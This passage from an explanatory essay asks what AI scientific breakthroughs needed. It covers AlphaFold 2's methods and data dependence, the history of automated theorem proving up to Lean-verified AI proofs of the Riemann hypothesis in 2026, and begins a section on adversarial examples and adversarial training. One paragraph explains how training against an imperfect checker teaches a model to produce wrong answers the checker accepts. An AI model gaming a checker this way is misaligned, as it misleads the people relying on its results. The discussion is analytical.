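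| Species | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | K | G | L | E |
| Second | A | E | G | V | K |
| Third | S | K | G | V | E |
| Fourth | S | E | G | L | K |

Positions 2 and 5 always change together. Whenever one has K, the other has E, which suggests that they touch. Positions 1 and 2 occur in all four combinations, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Position 3 never changes, so this method can't reveal what it touches.

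Mutual information measures the connection between two positions. If p(a) and p(b) are the frequencies of the letters at the two positions and p(a,b) is the frequency of the pair, it is the sum of p(a,b) × log₂[p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))] over all pairs that occur. This gives 2 × ½ × log₂(½ / ¼) = 1 bit for positions 2 and 5, and 0 for positions 1 and 2.

Four sequences are far too few in practice. If each letter at position 5 were a coin toss between K and E, it would line up perfectly with position 2 one time in eight. A protein with 100 positions has 4,950 pairs, so coincidences could produce hundreds of false contacts. With 30 independent sequences, the chance of such a coincidence for a given pair would fall to about two in a billion, but real sequences share ancestors, so they provide weaker evidence.

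Positions can also change together without touching, for instance because both touch a third position. From the start of CASP, researchers had hoped to predict contacts from positions that change together, but comparing one pair at a time could not separate indirect links from real contacts. Around 2010 they began to analyse all the pairs at once, which worked much better. In 2017 they showed that neural networks could predict contacts well even when a protein had few known relatives.

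The people working directly on the problem had identified a promising route about fifteen years before it worked well, a better record than ALPAC's with linguistics. But they needed sequences that biologists were collecting for many other purposes, as well as better statistics.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018. Like other leading groups that year, it used convolutional networks, the kind that had won the ImageNet contest. These networks treated the table of linked positions as an image and used it to predict a table of distances. The best scores on the hardest targets rose from about 40 to over 60, but DeepMind's first AlphaFold produced the best model for only about a third of the targets.

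DeepMind then redesigned the program around attention, the mechanism that researchers had invented for machine translation. AlphaFold 2 works as follows:

1. It searches databases for relatives of the protein and lines up their sequences, as in the table above. It also looks up a few related structures if there are any.
2. It sets up two tables of numbers. One has a row for each sequence and a column for each position. The other has an entry for every pair of positions.
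3. The network updates both tables in 48 successive blocks. Each table affects how the network updates the other, so a first guess about which positions are close can change how it reads the sequences.
4. It updates the pairs in groups of three, because distances have to fit together. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 6 Å from C, then A can't be more than 11 Å from C.
5. Another part of the network starts with all the amino acids at a single point. It then moves and turns each one separately until they form a structure.
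6. The program feeds its results back into the network several times. It also estimates how reliable each part of the structure is.

Training took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips. To supplement the limited number of known structures, DeepMind used an early version of the model to predict about 356,000 more, then trained the final version on both the known and predicted structures.

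Predicting protein structures did not require a theory of how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2 predicts hydrogen bonds correctly without a formula for scoring them. A conventional physical model removes small flaws from the predicted structure at the end, but does not make it more accurate by the usual measures. Predicting the final shape still leaves open how a chain folds into it. AlphaFold 2 only partly fits the pattern Sutton described in "The Bitter Lesson", because its designers built a good deal of knowledge about geometry and evolution into the network.

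### The 2020 result and what the sequences contributed

At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. Its median GDT-TS was 92.4, and it usually scored above 80 even on the hardest targets, where the second-best models scored below 60.

One assessor remarked that the AlphaFold 2 group was either close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues could check, because they had tried for almost a decade to determine the structure of one microbial protein from their X-ray data. They solved it readily when they used AlphaFold 2's prediction as a starting point. The program could not have copied the structure, since nobody had solved it before. AlphaFold 2 was also accurate on proteins outside the contest. Its median error was 1.46 Å on 3,144 newer structures without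 a close relative in the training data.

Jumper and colleagues ran two tests of how much the program relied on related sequences. In the first, they compared its accuracy on proteins with many and few known relatives. Accuracy dropped substantially below about 30 sequences, and having more than about 100 added little. The second test is more informative, because proteins with few relatives might also be difficult for other reasons. In that test, they ran the same trained networks on the same CASP14 proteins but removed some of the databases.

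| Databases removed | Average loss in GDT |
|---|---|
| Big Fantastic Database | 0.4 points |
| MGnify, which also holds sequences from environmental samples | 0.7 points |
| Both | 6.1 points |

Removing both databases lowered the score by much more than 1.1 points, the sum of the losses from removing each one alone, which shows that each could largely replace the other. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points, about the difference between AlphaFold 2 and its rivals on the hardest targets.

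Gene sequencing contributed more than 6.1 points, because the program could still search two other sequence databases. Neither test varied the number of structures used in training, so they can't show how large the Protein Data Bank had to be. But they make it very likely that the same network would have done much worse in the 1990s, when biologists had far fewer sequences.

### Rivals with the same data

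Other teams could use the same data. The Protein Data Bank is public, and several teams at CASP14 also used the Big Fantastic Database. If the data had been enough, at least one of them should have come close to AlphaFold 2. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* points out that other teams improved a great deal that year, but they remained far behind. For the microbial protein, 12 of the 20 highest-ranked groups submitted the output of the same public server, run by the Chinese company Tencent, as their best answer.

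DeepMind may also have won because it could afford more staff and more failed attempts. The AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors, more than most university groups could put on one program. But money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. According to Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, researchers elsewhere have since reproduced and extended much of the work. They could do so once they knew the method, though knowing that the problem was solvable must also have helped.

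Parts of the method came from outside DeepMind. Attention came from machine translation, and after the 2018 contest the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi had proposed training a single network to go from sequence to structure. DeepMind still had to invent other parts and make everything work together. Hassabis told Scientific American, in *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, that the system has 32 component algorithms and needs all of them. He probably overstated the need for all 32, since Jumper and colleagues found that networks with only one of the system's two ways of updating groups of three positions were also highly accurate.

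In *Starting at Go* (2023), the biologist James Rothman credits both decades of experimental work and DeepMind's new methods for AlphaFold 2's success. Comparisons support this. Teams that had the data but not the method did much worse, and AlphaFold 2 is much less accurate on proteins with few known relatives. In image recognition, by contrast, the main parts of the method had existed for more than twenty years before enough data and computing power were available.

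### Hassabis's account of waiting

Hassabis has described deliberately waiting to start the project. In *The hardest problem AI ever solved*, an interview published by Versolexis, he said a friend at Cambridge had told him about protein folding in the late 1990s. He thought it would suit AI one day, although no AI of that time could have tackled it. He told Scientific American that he tends to note down scientific problems that might later become suitable, much like the list Hamming recommended. DeepMind worked on games in the meantime and began on proteins in 2016, practically the day after its program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. He said in a lecture, reported in the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI*, that DeepMind's techniques were by then "mature enough and ready".

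Demis Hassabis looks for problems with a huge number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. Protein structure prediction had all three, and CASP provided the measure. He has applied the same thinking to drug discovery. In an interview with Dunn, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis unveils his vision for Isomorphic*, he said that someone with a great idea who starts ten years too early is "in for a world of pain". He took AlphaFold's success as the signal to begin work on drug discovery.

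Hassabis gave this account after AlphaFold had succeeded, so he may have been remembering a good guess as a plan. His account would be stronger evidence if he had published the list in the 1990s, including the problems that never became suitable or that others solved first.

The timing was also less neat than his account suggests. AlphaFold 2 uses a form of the transformer, which appeared only in 2017. About six months after the 2018 contest, DeepMind concluded that its first design would never be accurate enough. Hassabis says results then got worse for six months to a year, and the early AlphaFold 2 was much less accurate than its predecessor. So the techniques of 2016 were good enough to start with but not to solve the problem, and DeepMind found out what was missing by working on it.

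Waiting could work for Hassabis partly because other people kept studying protein structure. Experimenters kept determining structures one at a time, Moult and his colleagues ran a prediction contest every two years, and specialists improved the statistical methods for finding positions in protein sequences that change together. If they had all moved to other problems until AI was ready, DeepMind would have had much less to start from in 2016.

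### What the models still cannot predict

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as DNA, RNA and possible drugs. The public *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, which DeepMind runs with the European institute EMBL-EBI, now offers over 260 million predicted structures. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that DeepMind and its partners have added almost two million predicted complexes, in which several protein chains work as a unit. But Randolph reported in August 2026 that DeepMind had dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team, and that Jumper had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic.

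Moult told Randolph that a "whole string" of related problems remains. Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes and how other molecules will bind to them. About 30% of proteins in organisms whose cells have a nucleus may have no fixed shape, at least until they bind to another molecule.

Part of the shortage is clearly data. Most entries in the Protein Data Bank record one shape under one set of conditions, and DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 to produce the structure most likely to appear there. If a protein alternates between two shapes, the archive may contain only one. Binding is difficult for a different reason, which is that comparing related sequences helps much less. A newly designed drug has no evolutionary relatives, and an antibody and the virus it attacks have not evolved together over millions of years.

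Better ideas might still get more out of existing data. If a protein needs two shapes to do its job, evolution should preserve the contacts in both, and the related sequences may contain mixed traces of both sets. A method that could separate them would need fewer new experiments.

*我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories of CASP17, the latest contest, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team collected additional evolutionary information, ran several prediction programs side by side and selected the best of their structures. This is a little evidence that researchers can still improve results by combining existing methods and finding more related sequences. But the ranking only compares teams with each other, so it can't be used to judge how close the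 winning predictions came to the real structures.

For proteins that change shape, better prediction seems to depend more on new data than on new methods, because experimenters have recorded so few of the alternative shapes. A new method that predicted those shapes accurately from the data already archived would prove this wrong.

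## Proving mathematical theorems by machine

Automated theorem proving means having a computer find a proof of a mathematical statement without a person supplying the steps. AlphaFold 2 needed protein structures that biologists had spent decades determining, whereas a theorem-proving system can produce much of its own training data by generating thousands of attempted proofs and using a second program to check which are correct. In 2026 AI systems settled some of the best-known problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians had expected to require new theory. The case therefore raises the questions of what had to exist before machines could prove important theorems and whether the famous problems really required ideas that nobody had.

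### The forecast of 1958

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote one of the first theorem-proving programs, the Logic Theorist, in 1955 and 1956. It worked backwards from a theorem, using rules of thumb to look for statements from which the theorem would follow. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. In a 1958 article, Simon and Newell forecast that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.

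The logician Hao Wang soon showed that a systematic procedure could replace rules of thumb for this kind of logic. By 1960 his program had proved more than 200 theorems from the same book in under three minutes of computing. But these theorems only combined whole statements with words like "and", "or" and "not", so a computer could settle each one by checking a limited number of cases. Most mathematical theorems are about all numbers or all shapes, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can decide every statement of that kind.

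In 1965 John Alan Robinson published *resolution*, a single rule of inference that also covers such statements. Suppose a program knows that every multiple of 4 is even and that 12 is a multiple of 4. It can prove that 12 is even as follows:

1. It writes each fact as a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. The first fact becomes "x is not a multiple of 4, or x is even".
2. It adds the opposite of what it has to prove, "12 is not even".
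3. It looks for two lists with opposite alternatives, substituting values where necessary. Putting 12 for x in the first list gives "12 is not a multiple of 4, or 12 is even".
4. It cancels the opposites, "12 is even" and "12 is not even", which leaves "12 is not a multiple of 4".
5. This contradicts the second fact, so the assumption in step 2 was false.

Robinson proved that if a statement follows from the given facts, resolution can always reach the contradiction. So from 1965 researchers had a method that would work given unlimited time and memory, but no real computer had enough of either. If a program starts with 10 statements and every pair yields one new statement, it has 55 after one round, 1,495 after two and about 1.1 million after three. Nearly all of them are useless, and resolution provides no way to tell which to pursue.

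The best-known success of this approach came in 1996. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins had asked whether three rules are enough to define Boolean algebra, the arithmetic of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that order and grouping make no difference to "or". The third is

not(not(x or y) or not(x or not y)) = x.

Several mathematicians, including Alfred Tarski, had tried to answer the question. A program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory found a proof after about eight days of computing. The program was related to the resolution provers but specialised in equations. The problem suited it unusually well, since it involved one short equation and no large body of theory. The forecast was 28 years late if the result counts as important, and more than half a century late if it doesn't.

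In the 1970s Woody Bledsoe, a leading researcher in the field, argued that theorem provers needed the knowledge and rules of thumb that mathematicians use. He was right that they needed better guidance, but nobody managed to write enough of it down. Neural networks eventually learned it from text and practice, as they did with common sense.

### Lean as a test and a source of training data

Proof-checking programs developed largely separately from programs that search for proofs. The most important proof checker today is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify that software would work as intended. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks proofs starting from basic logical axioms.

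A very short Lean proof looks like this:

`example : Even 12 := ⟨6, rfl⟩`

The part before `:=` states that 12 is even. Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, defines a number n as even if some number r satisfies n = r + r, so a proof has to supply such an r. This one supplies 6, and `rfl` makes Lean check that 12 and 6 + 6 are the same. If someone writes 5 instead of 6, Lean rejects the proof.

Mathlib lets people build on earlier theorems without proving them again, but volunteers first had to translate centuries of mathematics into Lean. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich recalls software engineers using a few free hours at the weekend to take on single goals in a project on the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), by David Loeffler and Michael Stoll,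 describes a project on the Riemann zeta function that added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, so later provers had an agreed statement to prove.

Lean can also supply a training signal:

1. A model receives a theorem stated in Lean and writes many attempts at a proof.
2. Lean accepts or rejects each attempt.
3. Training adjusts the model's settings to make the accepted proofs more likely.
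4. The improved model tries harder theorems.

Suppose the model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. With 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Without a checker, someone would have to read all 300 attempts to find the three or so that are correct.

DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way. It translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, far more than people could have written by hand. In 2024 AlphaProof and a separate geometry program solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Experts translated the problems for the systems, which took up to three days on some of them, while students had nine hours in total. Results improved the following year (see table). Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists the two 2025 systems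 that used Lean.

| Year | System | Form of the proofs | Medal standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | Lean, and a special language for geometry | Silver |
| 2025 | Seed Prover (ByteDance) | Lean | Silver |
| 2025 | Aristotle (Harmonic) | Lean | Gold |
| 2025 | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Ordinary mathematical prose | Gold |

The last row shows that a model could reach gold-medal standard without writing its proofs in Lean. All these systems used large neural networks and a great deal of computing power. Lean becomes essential when a proof is too long or too strange for people to check, as happened in November 2026.

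Most of what theorem provers needed came from work with other aims. Language models grew out of translation and text prediction, and Lean came from software verification. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers working directly on theorem proving developed sound methods, but other methods later proved famous theorems.

### What the Riemann hypothesis seemed to need

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

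ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function, ζ(s), to almost all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood cases, ζ(s) is zero only when the real part of s is ½. These zeros determine how much the number of primes below a given value differs from the standard estimate. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that there are 78,498 primes below one million, while the standard estimate is about 78,627, an error of 129. If Riemann's hypothesis is true, a known theorem limits this error to about 550.

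Well before the proof, mathematicians said the hypothesis needed ideas they did not yet have. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Clear Hurdle in Quest to Decode Primes* (2022) reports that they had made very little progress on it and sometimes turned to slightly easier related problems. Paul Nelson, who solved one of these, called it a "far-fetched dream" that such work might shed light on the hypothesis itself. James Maynard of the University of Oxford, whose work had limited the possible exceptions to the hypothesis, thought his own techniques were the wrong ones. He said a proof would need "some big idea from somewhere else", according to kwnorton in *The Absurd Mathematician*. In March 2026 Terence Tao told Dwarkesh Patel, in an interview quoted by Understanding AI, that people prized the problem partly because they were fairly sure it required either a new type of mathematics or a new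 connection between two unconnected areas.

Forecasters expected a long wait for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Tao suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before the proof appeared, and that the forecast on the site Metaculus was 2035 a week before.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and also covered the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after confirming that:

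1. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis was correct;
2. the code compiled without errors, as dozens of people had found;
3. the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools;
4. several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers come with a proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes another check, which showed that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Mathematicians therefore knew that the proof was correct before anyone could explain it.

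### How the proof works

The proof adapts an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, where the task is to bound the number of solutions an equation has in a finite number system. His method is to construct a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If each of N solutions counts m times, then N × m ≤ d, so N is at most d/m. With degree 100 and tenfold zeros, there are at most 10 solutions.

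Differentiating a polynomial reveals its repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation. Alpöge found a substitute in a chain of theta lifts, which are standard ways of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude worked out that a sum over primes up to x needs a chain of about √x lifts, or around 1,000 for primes up to a million.

Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of the proof as a conflict between divisibility and size. A whole number divisible by 2²⁰ is either zero or at least 1,048,576 in size, so if another argument shows that it is smaller, it must be zero. The proof builds much more complicated objects with a similar conflict and uses them to derive an upper limit on certain sums over primes.

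The rest is better understood. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the code, explains that the upper limit rules out any zero with a real part above ½, because such a zero would push the sums past it. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs, so a zero with real part 0.4 would require one with real part 0.6, which is already ruled out. The only possible real part is therefore ½.

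### Known parts or new theory

Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that the November proof was several orders of magnitude more shocking than one OpenAI had announced on 6 October. In the earlier proof, an OpenAI model established the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that no zero has a real part above some fixed number smaller than 1. Keating thought it combined many ideas people had "toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. At first glance, he thought the November proof used "completely different ingredients". Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of the November proof was conceptual theory-building and how much relied on existing techniques.

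Later analyses have found many existing techniques in the proof. Besides theta lifts, the online guide lists Galois representations attached to automorphic forms and bounds from Iwasawa theory, all established number theory. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the final argument needs only 6.6% of the original code. The rest builds tools for it, many of them well-known theory that Mathlib lacked. Because the missing parts were known mathematics, Claude could write them out itself rather than wait for volunteers to finish the library.

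But an argument made of known tools can still contain a major new idea. As far as the published accounts show, nobody had previously used a chain of theta lifts to imitate Stepanov's repeated zeros. This fits the part of Tao's statement about a new connection between areas better than the part about a new type of mathematics. His date of 2050 counts as a failed prediction, but his condition hardly does, because almost any proof of a famous problem would satisfy it.

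Despite the proof's length, the main difficulty was not that it had too many steps for a person to assemble. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a rewritten proof, also produced with Claude's help. It has about 76,000 lines, which makes it roughly 230 times shorter than the original and about 3% of the size of Mathlib. They expanded the definitions into one long argument, simplified it across the old boundaries between files, and repackaged it. Some parts needed entirely new arguments.

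The written versions are long but manageable. Root.cz mentions two AI-assisted accounts of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge explained on X that his much-repeated figure of over 250,000 pages was a joke. Mathematicians have completed longer proofs, notably the classification of finite simple groups, which fills more than 10,000 journal pages. The hard part for people was probably finding the route among so many specialised theories, rather than writing the proof down.

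Mathematicians still have much to explain about the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but does not yet prove any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the later steps but omits the arithmetic bound on which they depend. A Zagreb team led by Siniša Slijepčević used its own AI platform to turn the whole proof into a written article with a clearer logical structure, according to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*. The more the argument can be reduced to a few reusable concepts, the stronger the case that a theory was missing. Alpöge expects it to be reduced a great deal. According to Hindustan Times, he wrote on X that the hypothesis "should be easy" and that its difficulty only shows how poor the current approach is.

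### Where the steps came from

AI systems supplied several of the intermediate results. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic asked Claude to attack the hypothesis. Claude failed, but Anthropic reports that the attempt produced a new result about the zeros of the zeta function as an "unintended byproduct". Alpöge's timeline of the November proof, which Mowshowitz summarises, begins with an argument that OpenAI released on 6 October and ends with the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. On 29 November the company Axiom Math extended the method to a further family of functions, assuming three outside theorems. Since a computer can check each of these results immediately, other people and models can build on them within days.

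Alpöge, who had wanted to solve this problem since childhood, also chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler setting that he understood. He attacked the problem directly, after preparing by learning many neighbouring subjects. Earlier direct attempts had helped to develop those subjects, and Slijepčević remarks that mathematicians built an enormous amount of deep theory while trying to prove the hypothesis. If the shortened proof still needs the number theory of the past sixty years, Riemann's contemporaries lacked necessary knowledge, and some of that knowledge exists because people kept trying to prove the hypothesis.

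A human proof would help show whether AI was necessary. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the generalised hypothesis for almost 12 years without AI. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, within about eight hours several people reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. On page 522 Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. Vakil took no position on whether the strategy was correct.

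Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad, considered the proof credible and without major gaps, and said its approach was completely different from Alpöge's. Masullo called the draft unfit for submission. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reports both statements. At the end of November, Datta still described the draft as incomplete, with gaps in the logic. For now, one expert reader has thought existing theory might be enough, but the draft does not prove that it is.

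### Other problems solved in 2026

The Riemann hypothesis is only one case, and a proof of 17 million lines is unusual. On 23 November, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, the problem of finding the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. Any algorithm must look at all m possible links in the network, and theirs is the first that always finishes in time proportional to m without random choices. They wrote that OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them.

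In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm for the problem and proved that no other algorithm based on comparing costs could be faster by more than a constant factor, but they did not know how fast it was. If the new algorithm also works by comparing costs, theirs must have run in linear time all along, and researchers had, in a sense, already had an answer for over twenty years. Three people could check and simplify the new argument, so its length was not what had kept earlier researchers from finding it.

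People could also understand the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture once it had been found. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed the conjecture in 2009. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are all 1 or −1 and whose value stays between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial has a low degree and its value varies noticeably, the conjecture says that flipping a single input, suitably chosen, must have a noticeable effect. This implies that, on most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture with an unreleased Anthropic model, on the third day of a run. Aaronson reported on his blog that Lean had certified the proof and that experts had gone through it and understood it.

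Elliptic curves provide a contrast. They are given by equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b, whose solutions in fractions can be combined to make new ones. The rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate the rest, leaving aside those that eventually repeat when combined with themselves. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. *Quanta Magazine* reported that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. They found curves of higher rank but did not settle whether ranks have an upper limit, and that question may well need more theory.

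OpenAI provides the fairest sample because its failures can be counted, which avoids some of the bias of looking only at famous successes. In October the company released work by an unreleased model that had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 (about 9%). This shows that hundreds of open problems were not waiting for a separate field to mature, although some of the 372 results are partial. The other 91% may not have been waiting either, since a single prompt is a small effort and the November results followed only weeks later.

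### Missing theory and long searches

Some problems require new theory, while others can be solved with existing theory but need a longer search than people can carry out. Subtracting three from two was a problem of the first kind before anyone had thought of negative numbers, because no amount of skill with the old numbers could produce an answer. The quasi-Riemann proof looks like the second kind, if Keating is right that it combined familiar ideas.

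Whether a theorem must wait for new concepts depends on who is searching for the proof, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a proof has ten steps, with ten plausible options at each, which makes 10¹⁰, or ten billion, possible sequences. A person who checks one sequence a minute would need about 19,000 years to try them all, while a machine that checks a million a second would need under three hours. If somebody then invents a concept that covers five of the old steps at once, the proof has only two steps, and the person can try all 100 possible sequences in under two hours.

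The person therefore needed new theory to solve a problem that the machine could solve by a long search. With twenty steps there would be 10²⁰ sequences, and the machine would need about three million years to try them all. It would then also need a new concept, or a much better way of choosing which steps to try. Real mathematicians and models both use concepts to shorten the search instead of trying every sequence. So a mathematician who said in 2020 that a problem was out of reach without new theory may have been right that people needed the theory, but wrong that the problem couldn't be solved without it.

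This is a problem for the advice to wait, which assumes that the distance to a solution depends only on the state of knowledge. It also depends on how fast the available searchers are, and in mathematics that speed changed enormously within a year. Mathematics also seems to have no equivalent of the slow step that limited progress in the five-step illustration with waiting times, since a computer can check every intermediate result.

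### Why checking is cheap in mathematics

Few other problems have software like Lean that can certify that an answer is right. Medicine and materials science have none, and a trial of a new drug takes years. Experiments on a physical robot wear out equipment and run no faster than real time.

An imperfect checker may do more harm than its error rate suggests. Suppose a model finds a correct answer once in 10,000 attempts and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the incorrect ones. It will then accept about 100 wrong answers for every right one, and training on the accepted answers will mostly teach the model to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts. Lean avoids this problem because its errors are extremely rare, which is not true of the automatic measures of translation quality.

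Lean also needs an exact statement to check a proof against. Maynard warned that people must make sure a Lean proof establishes the intended theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, specialists had already agreed on the wording. Nobody has written a comparable statement of what it means for a translation to be faithful or for an AI system to follow human intentions. Automated alignment research would have the same problem wherever people cannot state precisely what counts as success.

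The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including parts of AI research itself. Understanding AI says the necessary kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Lean-style checking may not always be necessary, since two systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad with answers in ordinary prose. But human graders could still identify definite right and wrong steps in those answers, which they cannot do for many useful tasks.

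## Resistance to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network gets it wrong. The best-studied kind is a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers reported in 2013 that such changes can fool image-recognition networks, including the convolutional kind that had just won the ImageNet contest. They have worked directly on the problem ever since, but it is still open. Some of them think progress has been slow because the field lacks a basic theory, but there are at least two other explanations.

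In the 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini described a network that correctly labelled a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After an almost invisible change to the picture, the network labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini was concerned that thousands of papers had not produced a network that can reliably tell a cat from guacamole, which any five-year-old can do. He did not think this particular mistake would ever hurt anyone.

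### Measuring robustness

The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has three colour values, making 3,072 numbers in all. The attacker may change each number by up to 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly whatever allowed change the attacker makes.

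Nobody can try every allowed change to an image, so testers run several strong attack programs and count the images that survive them all. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) that this count is only an upper limit on how many images would survive every allowed change, because a better attack might succeed where these failed. Such tests can therefore reveal a hole in a defence but can't show that it has none, whereas Lean can confirm that a proof is correct.

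Tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a network's score for "cat" were a weighted sum of the 3,072 inputs, with every weight of size w. On a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can move each input by 8/255, or about 0.031. If every change pushes the score down, the total drop is about 96w. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 1.7w. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind soon after the discovery. Real networks are not linear, but they often behave almost linearly over such short distances.

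### Training against the worst case

The main defence is *adversarial training*, which trains the network on attacked images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where no entry of δ is larger than ε.

Here x is an image, y its correct label, f_θ the network with settings θ, δ the attacker's change to the image, and L the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. The attacker looks for the allowed change that maximizes the loss. Training then adjusts the settings to minimize the average (E) of this worst loss over the images.

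A classifier with two inputs shows how this changes what a program learns. It computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. x₁ is 1 in nine out of ten cat pictures and −1 in the rest, and x₂ is 0.1 in all of them. Dog pictures have the same values with opposite signs. The attacker may change each input by up to ε = 0.3, and the loss is the share of wrong answers. For a cat picture, the worst change lowers the score by 0.3 × (|w₁| + |w₂|).

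| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Score of a typical cat | Score of the tenth cat | Largest drop | Errors without attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 20) | 3 | 1 | 6.3 | 0% | 100% |
| (1, 1) | 1.1 | −0.9 | 0.6 | 10% | 10% |

Ordinary training favors the first set of weights, which is always right on unaltered pictures. These weights rely on x₂, a faint but fully reliable signal that the attacker can easily reverse. Adversarial training favors the second set, which relies mainly on the stronger signal. No weights can get the error rate under attack below 10% in this example, and any that reach 10% also get the tenth picture wrong when nobody attacks. Training for robustness can therefore reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures.

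A deep network has no such formula for the worst change, so the training program has to search for it:

1. It starts from a small random change to the image.
2. It uses backpropagation to compute how the loss would respond to each pixel. The calculation is the same as for the weights.
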